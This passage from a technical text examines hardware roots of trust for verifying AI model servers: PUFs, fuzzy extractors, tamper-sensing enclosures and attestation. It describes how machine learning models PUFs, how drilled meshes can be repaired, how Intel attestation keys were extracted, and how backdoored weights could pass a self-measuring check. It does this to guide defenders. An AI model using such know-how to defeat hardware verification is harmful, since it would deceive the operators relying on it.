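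The common formats were only beginning to include such information in 2025. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add training-data sources and the hardware used to the OMS format, and the Sigstore project wanted machine-readable records so that much of the response to a compromise could be automated. The records may help most with that response. If researchers discover in two years that a popular dataset was poisoned, a supplier with complete records can look up the dataset's hash, find every model trained on it and revoke those models' reference values the same day. Without the records, the hospital would have to wait while the supplier tried to work out which models it had trained on that dataset.

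## Physical unclonable functions as the identity of a chip

A reference value describes software, and many servers can hold identical copies of it. To learn which server has answered, the hospital relies on a secret that exists in only one chip. The manufacturer can write this secret into the chip, or the chip can derive it from a physical unclonable function (PUF), whose responses come from random variations in production that the manufacturer does not control.

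### Bits from manufacturing differences

Nearly every processor contains static random-access memory (SRAM), fast memory that loses its contents without power. Each SRAM cell stores one bit, 0 or 1, in two small circuits that each keep the other in its current state. The two halves of the cell have the same design, but manufacturing variations make their transistors differ slightly in threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor switches on. When the power comes on, before any program has written to the cell, this mismatch tips it towards 0 or 1.

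A cell with a large mismatch shows the same value at almost every start. In a nearly balanced cell, electrical noise determines the value, so it varies between starts. Because the mismatches are random, the pattern across a few thousand cells differs from chip to chip. The firmware has to read the pattern before any program uses the memory, and should then overwrite it so that later programs can't copy it. A restart may not bring the pattern back. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, note that a system reset on Arm microcontrollers generally leaves the SRAM powered, so the cells keep whatever the last program wrote.

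An *arbiter PUF* uses a race instead. Two copies of a signal start together along two paths of nominally equal length, through N stages. Each stage receives one bit of a challenge, written as cᵢ = +1 or −1. At +1 the signals stay on their own paths, and at −1 they cross over. A small circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs one bit that depends on which signal arrives first. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, write the response as

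r = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N), where xᵢ = cᵢ · cᵢ₊₁ · … · c_N.

Here wᵢ is the difference in delay between the two paths at stage i, which varies from chip to chip. The products xᵢ account for the crossings, since each crossing moves the leading signal to the other path.

Suppose a chip with three stages has the delays (3, −5, 1), in picoseconds. For the challenge (+1, +1, +1), every xᵢ is 1, the sum is −1, and the response is −1. For (+1, −1, +1), the xᵢ are −1, −1 and 1, the sum is 3, and the response is +1. A second chip with the delays (−2, 4, 3) has the sums 5 and 1 and responds +1 both times, so the two chips respond differently only to the first challenge.

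### Uniqueness, reliability and uniformity

Engineers compare two readings by their fractional Hamming distance, the share of bits in which they differ. Three measures describe how good a PUF is:

- *Uniqueness* is the average distance between readings of different chips. The ideal is 50 per cent. If two chips differed in every bit, each would be the other's exact opposite, and anyone who had read one would know both.
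- *Reliability* is how closely repeated readings of one chip agree. Engineers often report it as the distance between them, ideally 0.
- *Uniformity* is the share of ones in a single chip's reading, ideally 50 per cent. If ones are more common, an attacker can guess bits better than by tossing a coin.

Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, read the SRAM of 17 NVIDIA graphics processors of the same type. Repeated readings of one GPU differed in about 5 per cent of the bits, while readings of different memory blocks and GPUs differed in 40 to 60 per cent. Li and Merchant (2026), in *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, reviewed 37 designs for PUFs that need no change to existing hardware. The distances between chips that they list for start-up SRAM designs range from about 43 to 51 per cent. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi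 report a uniformity of 0.52 and a uniqueness of 0.50 for a PUF made of organic transistors.

With distances this far apart, recognising a chip is easy. A verifier could accept any reading that differs from its record of the chip in fewer than a quarter of the bits, and would practically never confuse two of the GPUs. Deriving a cryptographic key is harder because a single wrong bit makes the key useless. If each bit is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a 128-bit reading is error-free only about once in 700 attempts.

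### Few responses or very many

A block of SRAM has only one start-up pattern. Researchers call a PUF with so few responses *weak*, but it can be quite secure if the chip keeps the pattern secret and derives a key from it.

A *strong* PUF has far more responses than anyone could record. An arbiter PUF with 64 stages, for example, accepts 2⁶⁴ challenges. A verifier can use such a PUF directly, without a key. Before delivery, it records the responses to many random challenges. For each check, it sends some of these challenges, compares the responses with its records, allowing for a few errors, and then deletes the used pairs. Each challenge also serves as a nonce, so an attacker can't pass a check by replaying old responses. At 128 challenges a day, a year's list has 46,720 pairs and takes up about 380 KB.

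The device needs no cryptography, which makes the method attractive for cheap sensors. But the method works only as long as nobody can predict a response they haven't seen.

### Learned models of arbiter circuits

The assumption that an attacker can't predict a PUF's responses to new challenges has failed for the arbiter PUF. The 64-stage version has 2⁶⁴ challenges but only 64 unknown delays. Its response depends on a weighted sum, which simple machine-learning methods can learn from recorded pairs. In a comparison in *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026), such models predicted responses to new challenges with more than 90 per cent accuracy. A verifier that tolerates 10 per cent errors couldn't tell such a model from the chip.

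Designers have responded with less regular circuits. An *XOR PUF* sends the same challenge to several arbiter circuits and combines their outputs into one bit, which flips whenever any one of them flips. This makes the response harder to learn but also noisier. If each of six circuits errs independently 5 per cent of the time, the combined bit is wrong about 23 per cent of the time. A *feed-forward PUF* uses the state of the race at an early stage as a challenge bit for a later one. But according to Fei and colleagues, both feed-forward designs and XOR PUFs with six circuits have been modelled to high accuracy using deep learning. The Interpose PUF, proposed in 2018, was broken in 2020, and a more varied feed-forward design from 2020 was broken in 2024.

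Good values for uniqueness and uniformity don't protect against modeling attacks, which have also broken designs that passed standard tests of randomness. The delays of two chips can be perfectly random, and most statistics of their responses can look random too, even though each chip's responses follow a formula that a program can fit.

Researchers keep proposing new designs that they claim are resistant. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* presents one whose responses the tested models predicted with only 50 to 53 per cent accuracy, hardly better than guessing. But its table also lists an accuracy of only 70 to 85 per cent for XOR PUFs, which seems inconsistent with the high accuracy that Fei and colleagues report. Such figures depend heavily on which attack the testers tried, and inventors seldom attack their own designs as hard as others do. *Cross-Layer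 Roots of Trust* (2026) adds that accuracy alone can mislead. Two PUFs may both become predictable eventually, one after a thousand recorded pairs and the other after ten million, so testers should also report the number of pairs.

To avoid relying on particular attacks, Fei and colleagues simulate many possible PUFs of a given design and estimate how well the challenge-response pairs an attacker has seen determine the next response. The result doesn't depend on any learning method, but it requires an accurate mathematical description of the circuit.

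It is safer to keep the PUF's responses inside the chip. If the chip uses them only to derive a key, an outsider has no challenge-response pairs to learn from. Weak PUFs work this way, and this seems the better choice for a server, which has ample computing power for ordinary cryptography. Noise in the responses is still a problem.

### From a noisy reading to a key

A *fuzzy extractor* turns noisy readings into the same key every time. In a common version, the chip goes through an enrolment once, usually in the factory:

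1. It reads its cells and obtains the response R.
2. It draws a random key k and encodes it with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy. The result is the codeword w. In the simplest code, w repeats each bit of k several times.
3. It stores the *helper data* h = w ⊕ R and erases k, w and R. The sign ⊕ means that two bits give 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

Later, whenever the chip needs the key, it reconstructs it:

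4. It reads the cells again and obtains R′, which differs from R in a few places.
5. It computes h ⊕ R′. This equals w except in the places where R′ differs from R.
6. It decodes the result, in the simplest case by majority vote, and recovers k.

Suppose one bit of k is 1 and the code repeats it seven times, so w is 1111111. If the seven cells read 0110100 at enrolment, the helper data are 1001011. A week later, the fourth cell flips and the cells read 0111100. Combining this with the helper data gives 1110111, and the majority is still 1.

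The helper data don't have to be secret, so the chip can store them in ordinary memory. As long as the cells are unbiased, someone who reads a string such as 1001011 but doesn't have the PUF can't tell whether the key bit is 0 or 1.

If each cell is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a majority vote over seven cells fails when at least four of them are wrong. The probability of this is

35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0027.

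That looks small, but the chip needs all 128 bits of the key, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − 0.0027)¹²⁸, or about 30 per cent. More repetition quickly reduces it:

| Cells per key bit | Error per key bit | Chance of losing a 128-bit key | Cells in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.27% | About 30% | 896 |
| 15 | 0.0034% | About 0.4% | 1,920 |
| 31 | 0.0000007% | Just under one in a million | 3,968 |

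Even the last row needs less than half a kilobyte of SRAM. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and equally often in each cell, but in practice some cells are much less stable than others.

Some error-correcting codes need fewer cells than plain repetition to reach the same reliability. *Implementation of an Image Tampering Detection System* (2024) describes a camera sensor that derives its key from small differences between pixels. Its bits are wrong 1.62 per cent of the time, including the effect of changes in voltage and temperature. The system uses a Reed–Muller code, which expands 6 bits to 32 and can correct up to 7 errors in each block. With 22 blocks, or 704 response bits, the chance of failure is about 0.8 in a million. Five-fold repetition would use almost as many response bits and fail about 0.5 per cent of the time.

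### What the helper data give away

Helper data always reveal something about the cells. With 15-fold repetition, an attacker can see from h which of the 15 cells had equal values at enrolment. If the cells are independent and unbiased, one bit remains completely unknown, which is enough to protect the key bit.

If the cells are biased, the helper data reveal information about the key. Suppose 60 per cent of a chip's cells start as 1. The helper data copy the cells when the key bit is 0, giving mostly ones, and invert them when it is 1, giving mostly zeros. An attacker can therefore count the ones in each group of 15 and guess the key bit correctly about 79 per cent of the time. The attacker's best guess at the whole 128-bit key succeeds with a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁴ instead of 2⁻¹²⁸. With seven-fold repetition, the probability would be about 2⁻⁶³, so more repetition makes the key more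 reliable but less secret. Even a uniformity of 0.52 would reduce the secrecy of the 15-fold version to about 106 bits.

One remedy is to enrol a longer secret and hash it down to 128 bits. At a bias of 60 per cent and 15 cells per bit, the secret would need roughly 370 bits, or 5,550 cells. Another remedy is to remove the bias beforehand. The camera sensor compares pairs of neighbouring pixels and records only which value is larger, so a tendency that both pixels share cancels out.

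The chip's maker has to measure the bias to know how much secrecy is left. According to Li and Merchant, few studies of software-readable PUFs quantify how much secrecy remains after error correction or how much information the helper data reveal. A buyer who reads only that a chip has a "128-bit PUF key" therefore can't assume that the key is as hard to guess as a random 128-bit key.

An attacker might also alter the helper data and watch how the chip reacts. The chip can guard against this by hashing the helper data together with the secret to form its final key K. Altered helper data then produce a different key, which is useless to the attacker, though the attacker can still disable the chip.

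### Temperature and ageing

The 10 per cent error rate in the example is higher than most chips show at room temperature, but a fuzzy extractor must work in the worst conditions it will meet. Zeinzinger and colleagues tested 14 boards of each of two closely related microcontrollers. They recorded a reference for every board at 25 °C and compared it with 50 new readings at each of three temperatures.

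| Average share of wrong bits | 10 °C | 25 °C | 50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F401RE | 5.29% | 3.87% | 5.35% |
| STM32F446RE | 6.79% | 4.24% | 7.72% |

Errors rose as the temperature moved away from the enrolment temperature in either direction. The highest error rate Zeinzinger and colleagues recorded was 11.4 per cent, for an STM32F446RE at 50 °C, almost three times the average at room temperature. The two microcontrollers come from the same product family, yet one was clearly noisier, and they couldn't explain why. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that test results for one chip model apply to another.

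They also tested a complete fuzzy extractor on short readings of 128 bits. When it tolerated 5 wrong bits, it recovered the reference at 25 °C but failed at 10 and 50 °C. When it tolerated 8, it worked at all three temperatures. Their extractor doesn't use error-correcting codes, and raising the tolerance from 5 to 8 bits increased its helper data from 81 KiB to 1,600 KiB. They conclude that conventional error-correcting codes are better suited to small devices.

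For the hospital's server, the two extremes would be a cold start after a power cut and a quick restart while the machine is hot. With seven cells per key bit, raising the error rate from 5 to 10 per cent raises the chance of losing the key from about 2.4 to 30 per cent.

As transistors age, a cell that holds its usual start-up value for a long time slowly becomes less likely to start with that value, so a reading taken after some years may differ more from the one at enrolment. Zeinzinger and colleagues mention that overwriting the cells after each reading helps. Writing the opposite of each cell's start-up value works best, because ageing then makes the cell more likely to start with its original value. But anyone who can read the opposite pattern can work out the original, so the chip has to keep other programs out of that memory.

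Manufacturers can also select the most stable cells at enrolment. In one method that Li and Merchant describe, the tester fills the memory with ones, cuts the power briefly and notes which cells have flipped to zero, since these are the most strongly biased towards zero. The study behind the method reported no errors in the selected cells. However, selection adds time in the factory, and the device has to store a record of which cells to use. If errors increase during use, the chip can enrol again while it can still recover the old key.

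### The chip and the software in one tag

A key from a PUF identifies a chip, but it is the same whatever software the machine runs. To detect a change in software, the machine has to combine the key with a hash:

tag = MAC_K(n ‖ H(S)).

K is the key from the PUF, n is the hospital's nonce, and S is the state being checked, such as the weights, code and settings. A hospital that has K and the reference value for H(S) computes the expected tag and compares it with the one it receives.

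| What the attacker does | What the hospital receives |
|---|---|
| Runs the approved software on a different chip | A wrong tag, because K is different |
| Installs backdoored weights on the right chip | A wrong tag, because H(S) is different |
| Sends yesterday's tag | A wrong tag, because n is different |
| Installs backdoored weights on the right chip and supplies the old H(S) | A correct tag |

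A PUF does not solve the problem in the last row, that of a machine measuring itself. Only the component that measures the software should be able to use K. A chip can also mix a hash of its first firmware into the key, as DICE does, and some designs combine a PUF with a timed checksum.

A MAC uses the same key on both sides, so K has to leave the chip once, during enrolment, and anyone who obtains the hospital's copy can forge tags. The chip could instead derive a pair of signing keys from K. Then only the public key leaves the chip, and the signed attestation report works as before.

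The camera system nearly implements this formula. It is meant to protect the cable between an image sensor and the computer that runs an AI model, because an attacker who alters pixels in transit can make the model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Each time it starts, the sensor hashes its current pixel response to get a key. The system uses a *reverse* fuzzy extractor, so the computer does the harder work of correcting errors. The computer uses a response stored at enrolment to derive the same key. The sensor then sends a MAC with every image, and the computer checks it in a protected part of its processor.

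In the test, the computer accepted a normal image and rejected two whose pixels the researchers had changed after the MAC calculation. They also regenerated 132,000 blocks of the response in a single environment and never found more than 4 wrong bits in 32, while the code can correct 7. The MAC replaces unused pixels and adds practically no data. However, a separate programmable chip beside the sensor calculated the MAC, so the link between them was unprotected. The researchers also didn't run the AI model. As described, the MAC covers only the image, without a nonce or image number, so an attacker on the cable could presumably resend an earlier image with its valid MAC until the next restart.

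### PUFs in processors and GPUs

The camera had a sensor designed for the purpose, whereas the hospital's server has ordinary processors. Van Aubel and colleagues searched such processors for PUFs that the makers hadn't advertised. They found none in an AMD processor first manufactured in 2011. Some of its registers held only zeros, and others held data left by the program that had started the machine. The processor also wiped its cache before anyone could read it.

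The NVIDIA GTX 295, an older graphics card, was more promising. Each of its GPUs has 480 KiB of SRAM that ordinary programs can use, and the researchers could read nearly all of it in its start-up state, enough for almost a thousand keys at 31 cells per bit. But after a driver update, much of the memory was cleared before they could read it. The test also failed on a newer NVIDIA card and never worked on ATI cards. Manufacturers have a good reason to clear the memory, because otherwise one program could read data left behind by another.

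Van Aubel and colleagues point out a more basic problem. If software can read the start-up pattern, anyone with full administrative rights can copy it and impersonate the machine. The hospital's administrator has these rights, so this kind of PUF would not protect against him. They suggest giving processors an instruction that uses the PUF without ever releasing its data.

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) propose using PUFs to stop stolen models from running on other devices. The owner encrypts the weights with a key derived from a fingerprint of the authorised device, so decrypting them on any other device produces useless numbers. They rate breaking a lock based on an SRAM PUF as "infeasible", and therefore harder than breaking locks based on their two other fingerprints, which mostly identify a type of GPU. One of these is the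 number of clock cycles taken by a series of additions. It has at most 20 bits and was the same for an RTX 2080 Ti and an RTX 8000.

Clifford and colleagues cite the GPU result of Van Aubel and colleagues as an example of a usable PUF, although it had already stopped working on newer drivers and cards. Their rating also assumes an attacker who has the encrypted model but not the authorised device, which fits a thief but not an administrator. They state that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own. Locking the model to a device might protect the supplier's investment, but the hospital would still need a hash to know whether the server is running the right weights.

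The review by Li and Merchant shows how far PUFs on existing hardware are from routine use:

| Source of the response | Time needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM at start-up | Milliseconds to seconds | Normally unavailable once the machine is running |
| Main memory left without its regular refresh | About 1 to 6 minutes | Too slow to repeat at every model load |
| Main memory read faster than it should be | About 3 to 90 milliseconds | Software needs fine control of the memory's timing |
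| Processor circuits pushed beyond their speed or voltage limits | Microseconds | No demonstration on an unmodified commercial processor |

One design for GPUs, called G-PUF, overclocks the GPU until matrix multiplications go wrong and uses the errors as the response. Responses from different GPUs differed in 55.6 per cent of their bits, and repeated responses from the same GPU differed in 9.9 per cent, about the error rate of the worked example. Running a language model is also mostly matrix multiplication, so a server would have to stop answering questions while its GPU was being identified this way.

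Li and Merchant consider start-up SRAM suitable for recovering a key during boot. For a running machine, they consider deliberately fast memory reads the most practical memory PUF. But in all these designs, low-level software produces the response. An attacker who controls the operating system or driver may be able to query the PUF at will, replay old responses or replace the helper data. These PUFs could make it harder to copy a model from a stolen phone, but they are a poor defence against the operator of a server.

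*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a related method, which identifies a consumer NVIDIA Blackwell card by small differences in how quickly it accesses memory and ties it to a place in the network. A customer who rents the card can take the measurements without administrative rights or a key from NVIDIA. The method is useful where nothing better exists, but the customer would have to be sure that the timings come from a live card rather than an old recording supplied by the host.

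### A secret burned into fuses

NVIDIA's H100 instead has its identity key burned into fuses, tiny connections that can't be restored once blown. According to Gu and colleagues, only one security processor on the GPU can read these fuses.

Fuses give the same value at high temperatures and after ten years, without helper data or error correction. But the key remains in the chip when the power is off, so a laboratory can search for it with no time limit. With a PUF, the stored helper data alone aren't enough to recover the key. An attacker also has to measure the cells, which is delicate because opening the chip may disturb them. A PUF also means the manufacturer doesn't have to send keys to the factory, though the same is true of a chip that generates its own fused key.

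The difference shrinks once the machine is running, because both kinds of chip then hold the key in usable form, and an attacker may be able to infer it from power consumption or electromagnetic radiation. Decoding a PUF response adds another calculation that can leak in this way. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package, the case where a PUF would help most.

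For the hospital, who can read the key matters more than where it comes from. A fused key that only a security processor can read protects against the server's administrator better than a PUF that any privileged program can read, which gives no such protection. The hospital would therefore gain little by insisting on a PUF for a server in a guarded data centre, but it might reasonably want one in a device left unattended in a patient's home. Neither kind of key changes when someone attaches a probe to the wires outside the chip, unless the manufacturer has made the enclosure part of the PUF.

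## Detecting physical tampering

A probe on the wires between the processor and the memory does not change any of the bytes that the server hashes. If a technician attaches one to the hospital's server, the server still holds the approved weights W, computes the correct measurement m = r and signs it with a genuine key. Everything in the attestation report is still true, even though the technician can record the data passing along the wires.

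A hash can miss a replaced part. Measured boot records firmware and software, so it reveals a substitute network card only if the card's firmware differs and an earlier boot stage reads that firmware. A power supply with a hidden transmitter may have no firmware to read. A PUF inside the processor doesn't help either, because it depends only on the processor's own circuits. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, point out that such a PUF typically can't reveal whether someone attacked other parts of the system while the power was off. To detect these attacks, the machine needs an enclosure that an intruder has to disturb to reach the parts inside.

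### Tamper evidence and tamper response

*Tamper evidence* is a trace that an inspector can find later, such as a broken seal or a camera recording. *Tamper response* takes effect during the intrusion, usually by erasing the machine's keys. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss both for AI chips that could prove or enforce limits on their own use. They think tamper evidence can be enough where inspectors have access and misuse doesn't have to be stopped immediately. They note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but that it would probably be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

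As with the blocks of a file, a random sample of a few hundred accelerators from a data centre with 100,000 would probably reveal tampering if 1 per cent had been altered, but would almost certainly miss a single altered one. Sampling therefore suits a treaty on large-scale training, where a cheat would need many altered chips. It is less useful to the hospital, which depends on one particular server. Even inspecting that server might reveal a broken seal only after someone had copied letters from it.

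Security modules for cryptographic keys have used tamper response for decades. In IBM's 4765, a flexible sheet printed with fine conductive tracks wraps the whole circuit board, and hard resin covers the sheet. Anyone who cuts through is likely to break a track, and a monitoring circuit then erases the keys. A battery has to power this circuit from the factory onwards, even during shipping, and the keys are lost when it runs out. Immler and colleagues report that manufacturers typically send such devices by priority post in insulated boxes with gel packs, because extreme temperatures can set off a false alarm. IBM specifies an operating range of only 10 to 35 °C for the 4765.

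Erasing keys protects secrets, but the owner could still use the hardware afterwards. To enforce a limit on what an accelerator may do, the response to tampering has to disable the chip permanently before the intruder can remove the limit. Petrie and Aarne list options including capacitors that destroy circuits with a voltage surge and tiny switches in the chip that change irreversibly. They also suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation.

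Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although researchers did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still expect that a state could probably get into the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

### A cover that works as a PUF

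An enclosure doesn't need the battery if its key comes from its own irregularities. Immler and colleagues first built such an envelope in 2018 with a special manufacturing process. A year later they made a cover from ordinary flexible circuit board, which many factories can produce. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) lists higher sensitivity and easier handling as advantages of this approach. Handling is easier because the owner can switch the device off completely.

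The cover is about a quarter of a millimetre thick. Inside it, 16 transmitting electrodes cross 16 receiving ones, forming a mesh of long, thin tracks with narrow gaps over the whole cover. Each crossing acts as a small capacitor. Etching leaves the tracks slightly uneven, so the capacitances differ from cover to cover in ways the manufacturer can't control.

These differences are tiny compared with the capacitances themselves, so the measuring circuit drives two neighbouring transmitting electrodes with opposite signals and records only the difference between them. Whatever affects both equally, such as a thicker board or a warmer room, largely cancels out. Eight pairs of transmitters and 16 receivers give 128 values.

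In the factory, the device then does the following:

1. It checks every electrode for breaks and short circuits.
2. It measures the 128 values, averaging ten readings of each to reduce noise.
3. It sorts each value into one of 40 ranges, so that a slightly different reading normally gives the same result.
4. It derives a key K from the ranges, encrypts its firmware and secrets with K, and stores helper data for later error correction. It then discards K.

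At every start, it repeats the first three steps and uses the helper data to recover K, as in any fuzzy extractor. It can then decrypt its firmware. While it runs, the secrets are unencrypted in ordinary memory, so the circuit keeps measuring the cover and triggers their erasure if something changes. This monitoring is necessary because deriving a key is slow. The start-up measurement alone takes 384 milliseconds, and Petrie and Aarne warn that some attacks require a response within about a millisecond.

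The ranges have to be wide enough for ordinary variation. In the circuit's own units, noise has a standard deviation of 39, and temperature shifts a value by up to 130. Allowing for both in either direction gives

2 × 3.29 × 39 + 2 × 130 ≈ 517,

and Immler and colleagues use about 500. The factor 3.29 means that noise alone pushes a value out of its range about once in a thousand readings. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the 128 values is wrong is about 12 per cent, so the device needs error correction even at room temperature. Between −20 and +60 °C, typically fewer than five values were wrong. That result comes from one measuring circuit and three covers, whereas the noise figures come from 115 covers.

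### What a drill does to the key

The tracks are 0.1 mm wide and 0.1 mm apart, so a 0.3 mm hole always cuts at least one transmitting and one receiving electrode. A 0.2 mm hole still cuts at least one electrode, but a 0.1 mm hole may miss them all. Immler and colleagues chose 0.3 mm as their target because it matches industry practice and thinner drills and probes are too short to reach far into the enclosure.

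A cut electrode disturbs all the values it contributes to. For one transmitter and one receiver, these are 16 + 8 − 1 = 23 values. An attacker who wants the key then has to guess them, and each is worth at least 3.46 bits:

| Damage to the cover | Values changed, out of 128 | What the attacker has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.3 mm hole | At least 23 | About 80 bits |
| A 5 mm hole, with the broken tracks reconnected | 18 | About 62 bits |
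| A 0.3 mm hole, with the broken tracks reconnected | 8 | About 28 bits |

A computer can try 2²⁸ keys quickly, so in the last row's case the key alone no longer protects the device. But the attacker would also need the other 120 values, and Immler and colleagues know of no way to get them through such a small hole. A further check, which compares the capacitances themselves instead of the differences, still revealed both repaired holes. The test for broken tracks detects unrepaired cuts before the device derives a key, so the researchers had to switch it off to continue.

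The table also shows why error correction needs a limit. A device that tolerated ten wrong values would start more reliably on a hot day, but it would also recover its key after the 0.3 mm hole had been drilled and repaired. The margin is narrow, because temperature causes up to five wrong values and drilling caused only eight. Immler and colleagues admit this and suggest materials that are harder to repair.

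The inventors ran these tests themselves and considered only attempts to penetrate the mesh. They regard removing the cover intact as impractical because glue, screws and resin hold it in place, but the covers they tested had no resin. X-ray images showed the layout of the mesh but nothing useful about the key. Independent attackers with other tools might do better, so the results are good evidence that the cover protects against a drill, but weaker evidence that it protects against a well-equipped laboratory.

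### Binding the chip to its surroundings

The cover's key depends on the cover, not on the chip beneath it. A design from the US research centre Sandia National Laboratories' *Hardware device to physical structure binding and authentication*, a patent application filed in 2010, combines the two. The chip contains an internal PUF with the value P_int. The structure around it, which could be a case or a circuit board, provides an external PUF value P_ext. A logic circuit in the chip combines them into a binding value, for example as

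B = H(P_int ‖ P_ext),

and the chip uses B to answer a verifier's challenge.

Moving the genuine chip into another case changes P_ext, and putting a different chip into the genuine case changes P_int. Either change makes B wrong, so the answer fails. With P_int alone, the genuine chip would still pass in another case. Both values are noisy, so each needs error correction before hashing. An authorised repair that replaces the case also changes B, so the owner then has to enrol the machine again.

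Radio waves can replace a mesh for detecting tampering with a whole computer. *Enclosure-PUF*, a talk by Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte at the Chaos Communication Congress, describes a system that measures how electromagnetic waves travel through an object. Inside a closed metal case, waves reflect off every board, cable and wall, so the signal that reaches a receiver depends on the whole arrangement. Inserting a probe or removing a part changes the reflections. Zenger and colleagues say the system can easily be added to off-the-shelf computers.

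It probably has the same weakness as the mesh, on a larger scale. Spinning fans, heat and a slipped cable also change the reflections, and the more of this variation the system tolerates, the more an intruder can hide. A thin plastic tool reflects much less than a metal one, and Petrie and Aarne mention that tests of one radio-sensing prototype had so far used only metallic probes.

### Heat, repairs and numbers

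Immler and colleagues put the heatsink under the cover, which works for a small security module, but an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), air cooling alone stops being practical above roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack. That limit allows at most 25 such chips, even if nothing else in the rack produced heat. Denser racks need liquid cooling, so pipes must pass through the enclosure.

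An enclosure between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure also surrounds the cooling plate, it needs openings for air or liquid, and an attacker might insert a probe through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metallised foam that blocks any straight path, and monitoring the foam's shape by radio. For liquid cooling, they propose a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside. Someone would have to build and attack these designs before anyone could assume that they work at 1,200 watts per chip.

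Hardware cannot be repaired inside an enclosure that nobody may open. Immler and colleagues designed theirs so that not even the legitimate owner can service the contents. If 5 per cent of accelerators failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have about a 98 per cent chance of at least one failure annually. The operator could include spare chips and keep the rack running without the broken ones. Petrie and Aarne think this is easier where all chips connect through central switches than in grids like Google's, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. Enclosing each accelerator separately limits the loss from a failure to one chip, but requires 72 enclosures.

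False alarms are also a problem at large scale. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s for training. If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year and destroyed its chip, a developer with 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 a year. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Immler, list robust protection against tampering, cost and the time needed for large-scale use among the open problems.

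Petrie and Aarne guess that a developer might ordinarily accept 1 to 2 per cent extra cost, and 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation. They also estimate that protection built into the accelerators themselves would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unprotected chips in frontier development. Enclosures for whole trays or racks could arrive sooner because they don't have to fit one particular chip.

Until then, much of the protection has to come from the building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires entrances that stop an intruder from following someone in, and shielded racks for the most sensitive models. It also calls for accelerators that protect a model even during a physical attack by decrypting data only internally and encrypting it again before it leaves. A probe on the wires outside would then record only encrypted data.

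### Attestation keys from genuine processors

Encrypting memory traffic does not always protect it from someone with physical access to the server. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 researchers with such access obtained attestation keys from genuine Intel processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The processors encrypted their memory, but the same data at the same address always gave the same encrypted result, so someone watching the memory traffic could infer secrets from the repeated values.

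Whoever has such a key can sign a report with any measurements and today's nonce, and the report will pass every comparison in the hospital's protocol. The key doesn't have to come from the hospital's server. If the hospital accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can buy one, extract its key and forge reports until Intel revokes the key.

This matters for AI because TEEs already protect valuable work. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, an announcement of one of the studies, lists training proprietary AI models among their uses. A GPU report can't make up for a forged CPU report, even if the GPU's own key is safe, because the hospital relies on the CPU's report to learn which software checked the GPU and now controls it. An attacker could present a forged CPU report with a genuine GPU report and process the letters on unprotected hardware.

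Intel's October 2025 security notice, *TEE.fail*, lists three generations of Xeon server processors with DDR5 memory to which the researchers had extended their work. It states that the findings do not change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Rezabek and colleagues note that AMD also excludes them. The exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a cloud provider it trusts to guard them. It is less helpful to the hospital, because the attestation report doesn't show whether the processor is in a guarded hall or an attacker's workshop.

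A lasting remedy would need new hardware that encrypts memory differently each time, even when the data is the same. Intel's older protection for consumer processors worked this way and resisted such attacks, but Sakurai writes that Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. As of 2026, he considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

### Proving who guards the machine

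A verifier that still wants to rely on these processors can instead check who has custody of them. Rezabek and colleagues propose *Data Center Execution Assurance* (DCEA), which adds a TPM to the CPU's report:

1. The cloud provider certifies the TPM of each host machine in its data centres, or a virtual TPM that the host provides.
2. The TPM records what the host and the virtual machine load at start-up.
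3. The CPU's report identifies the TPM's attestation key, and the verifier compares the start-up measurements in both reports.
4. If they match and the provider's certificate is valid, the verifier concludes that the virtual machine is running in one of the provider's data centres.

This proof of location requires trusting the provider. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own customers' machines. That is plausible for the company as a whole, but less so for a technician who takes a bribe, or for a provider whose government orders it to cooperate. DCEA also inherits the weaknesses of TPMs, some of which attackers have exploited without physical access. The prototype runs on Intel processors in Google's cloud. AMD processors would first need a way to record what a virtual machine loads after launch.

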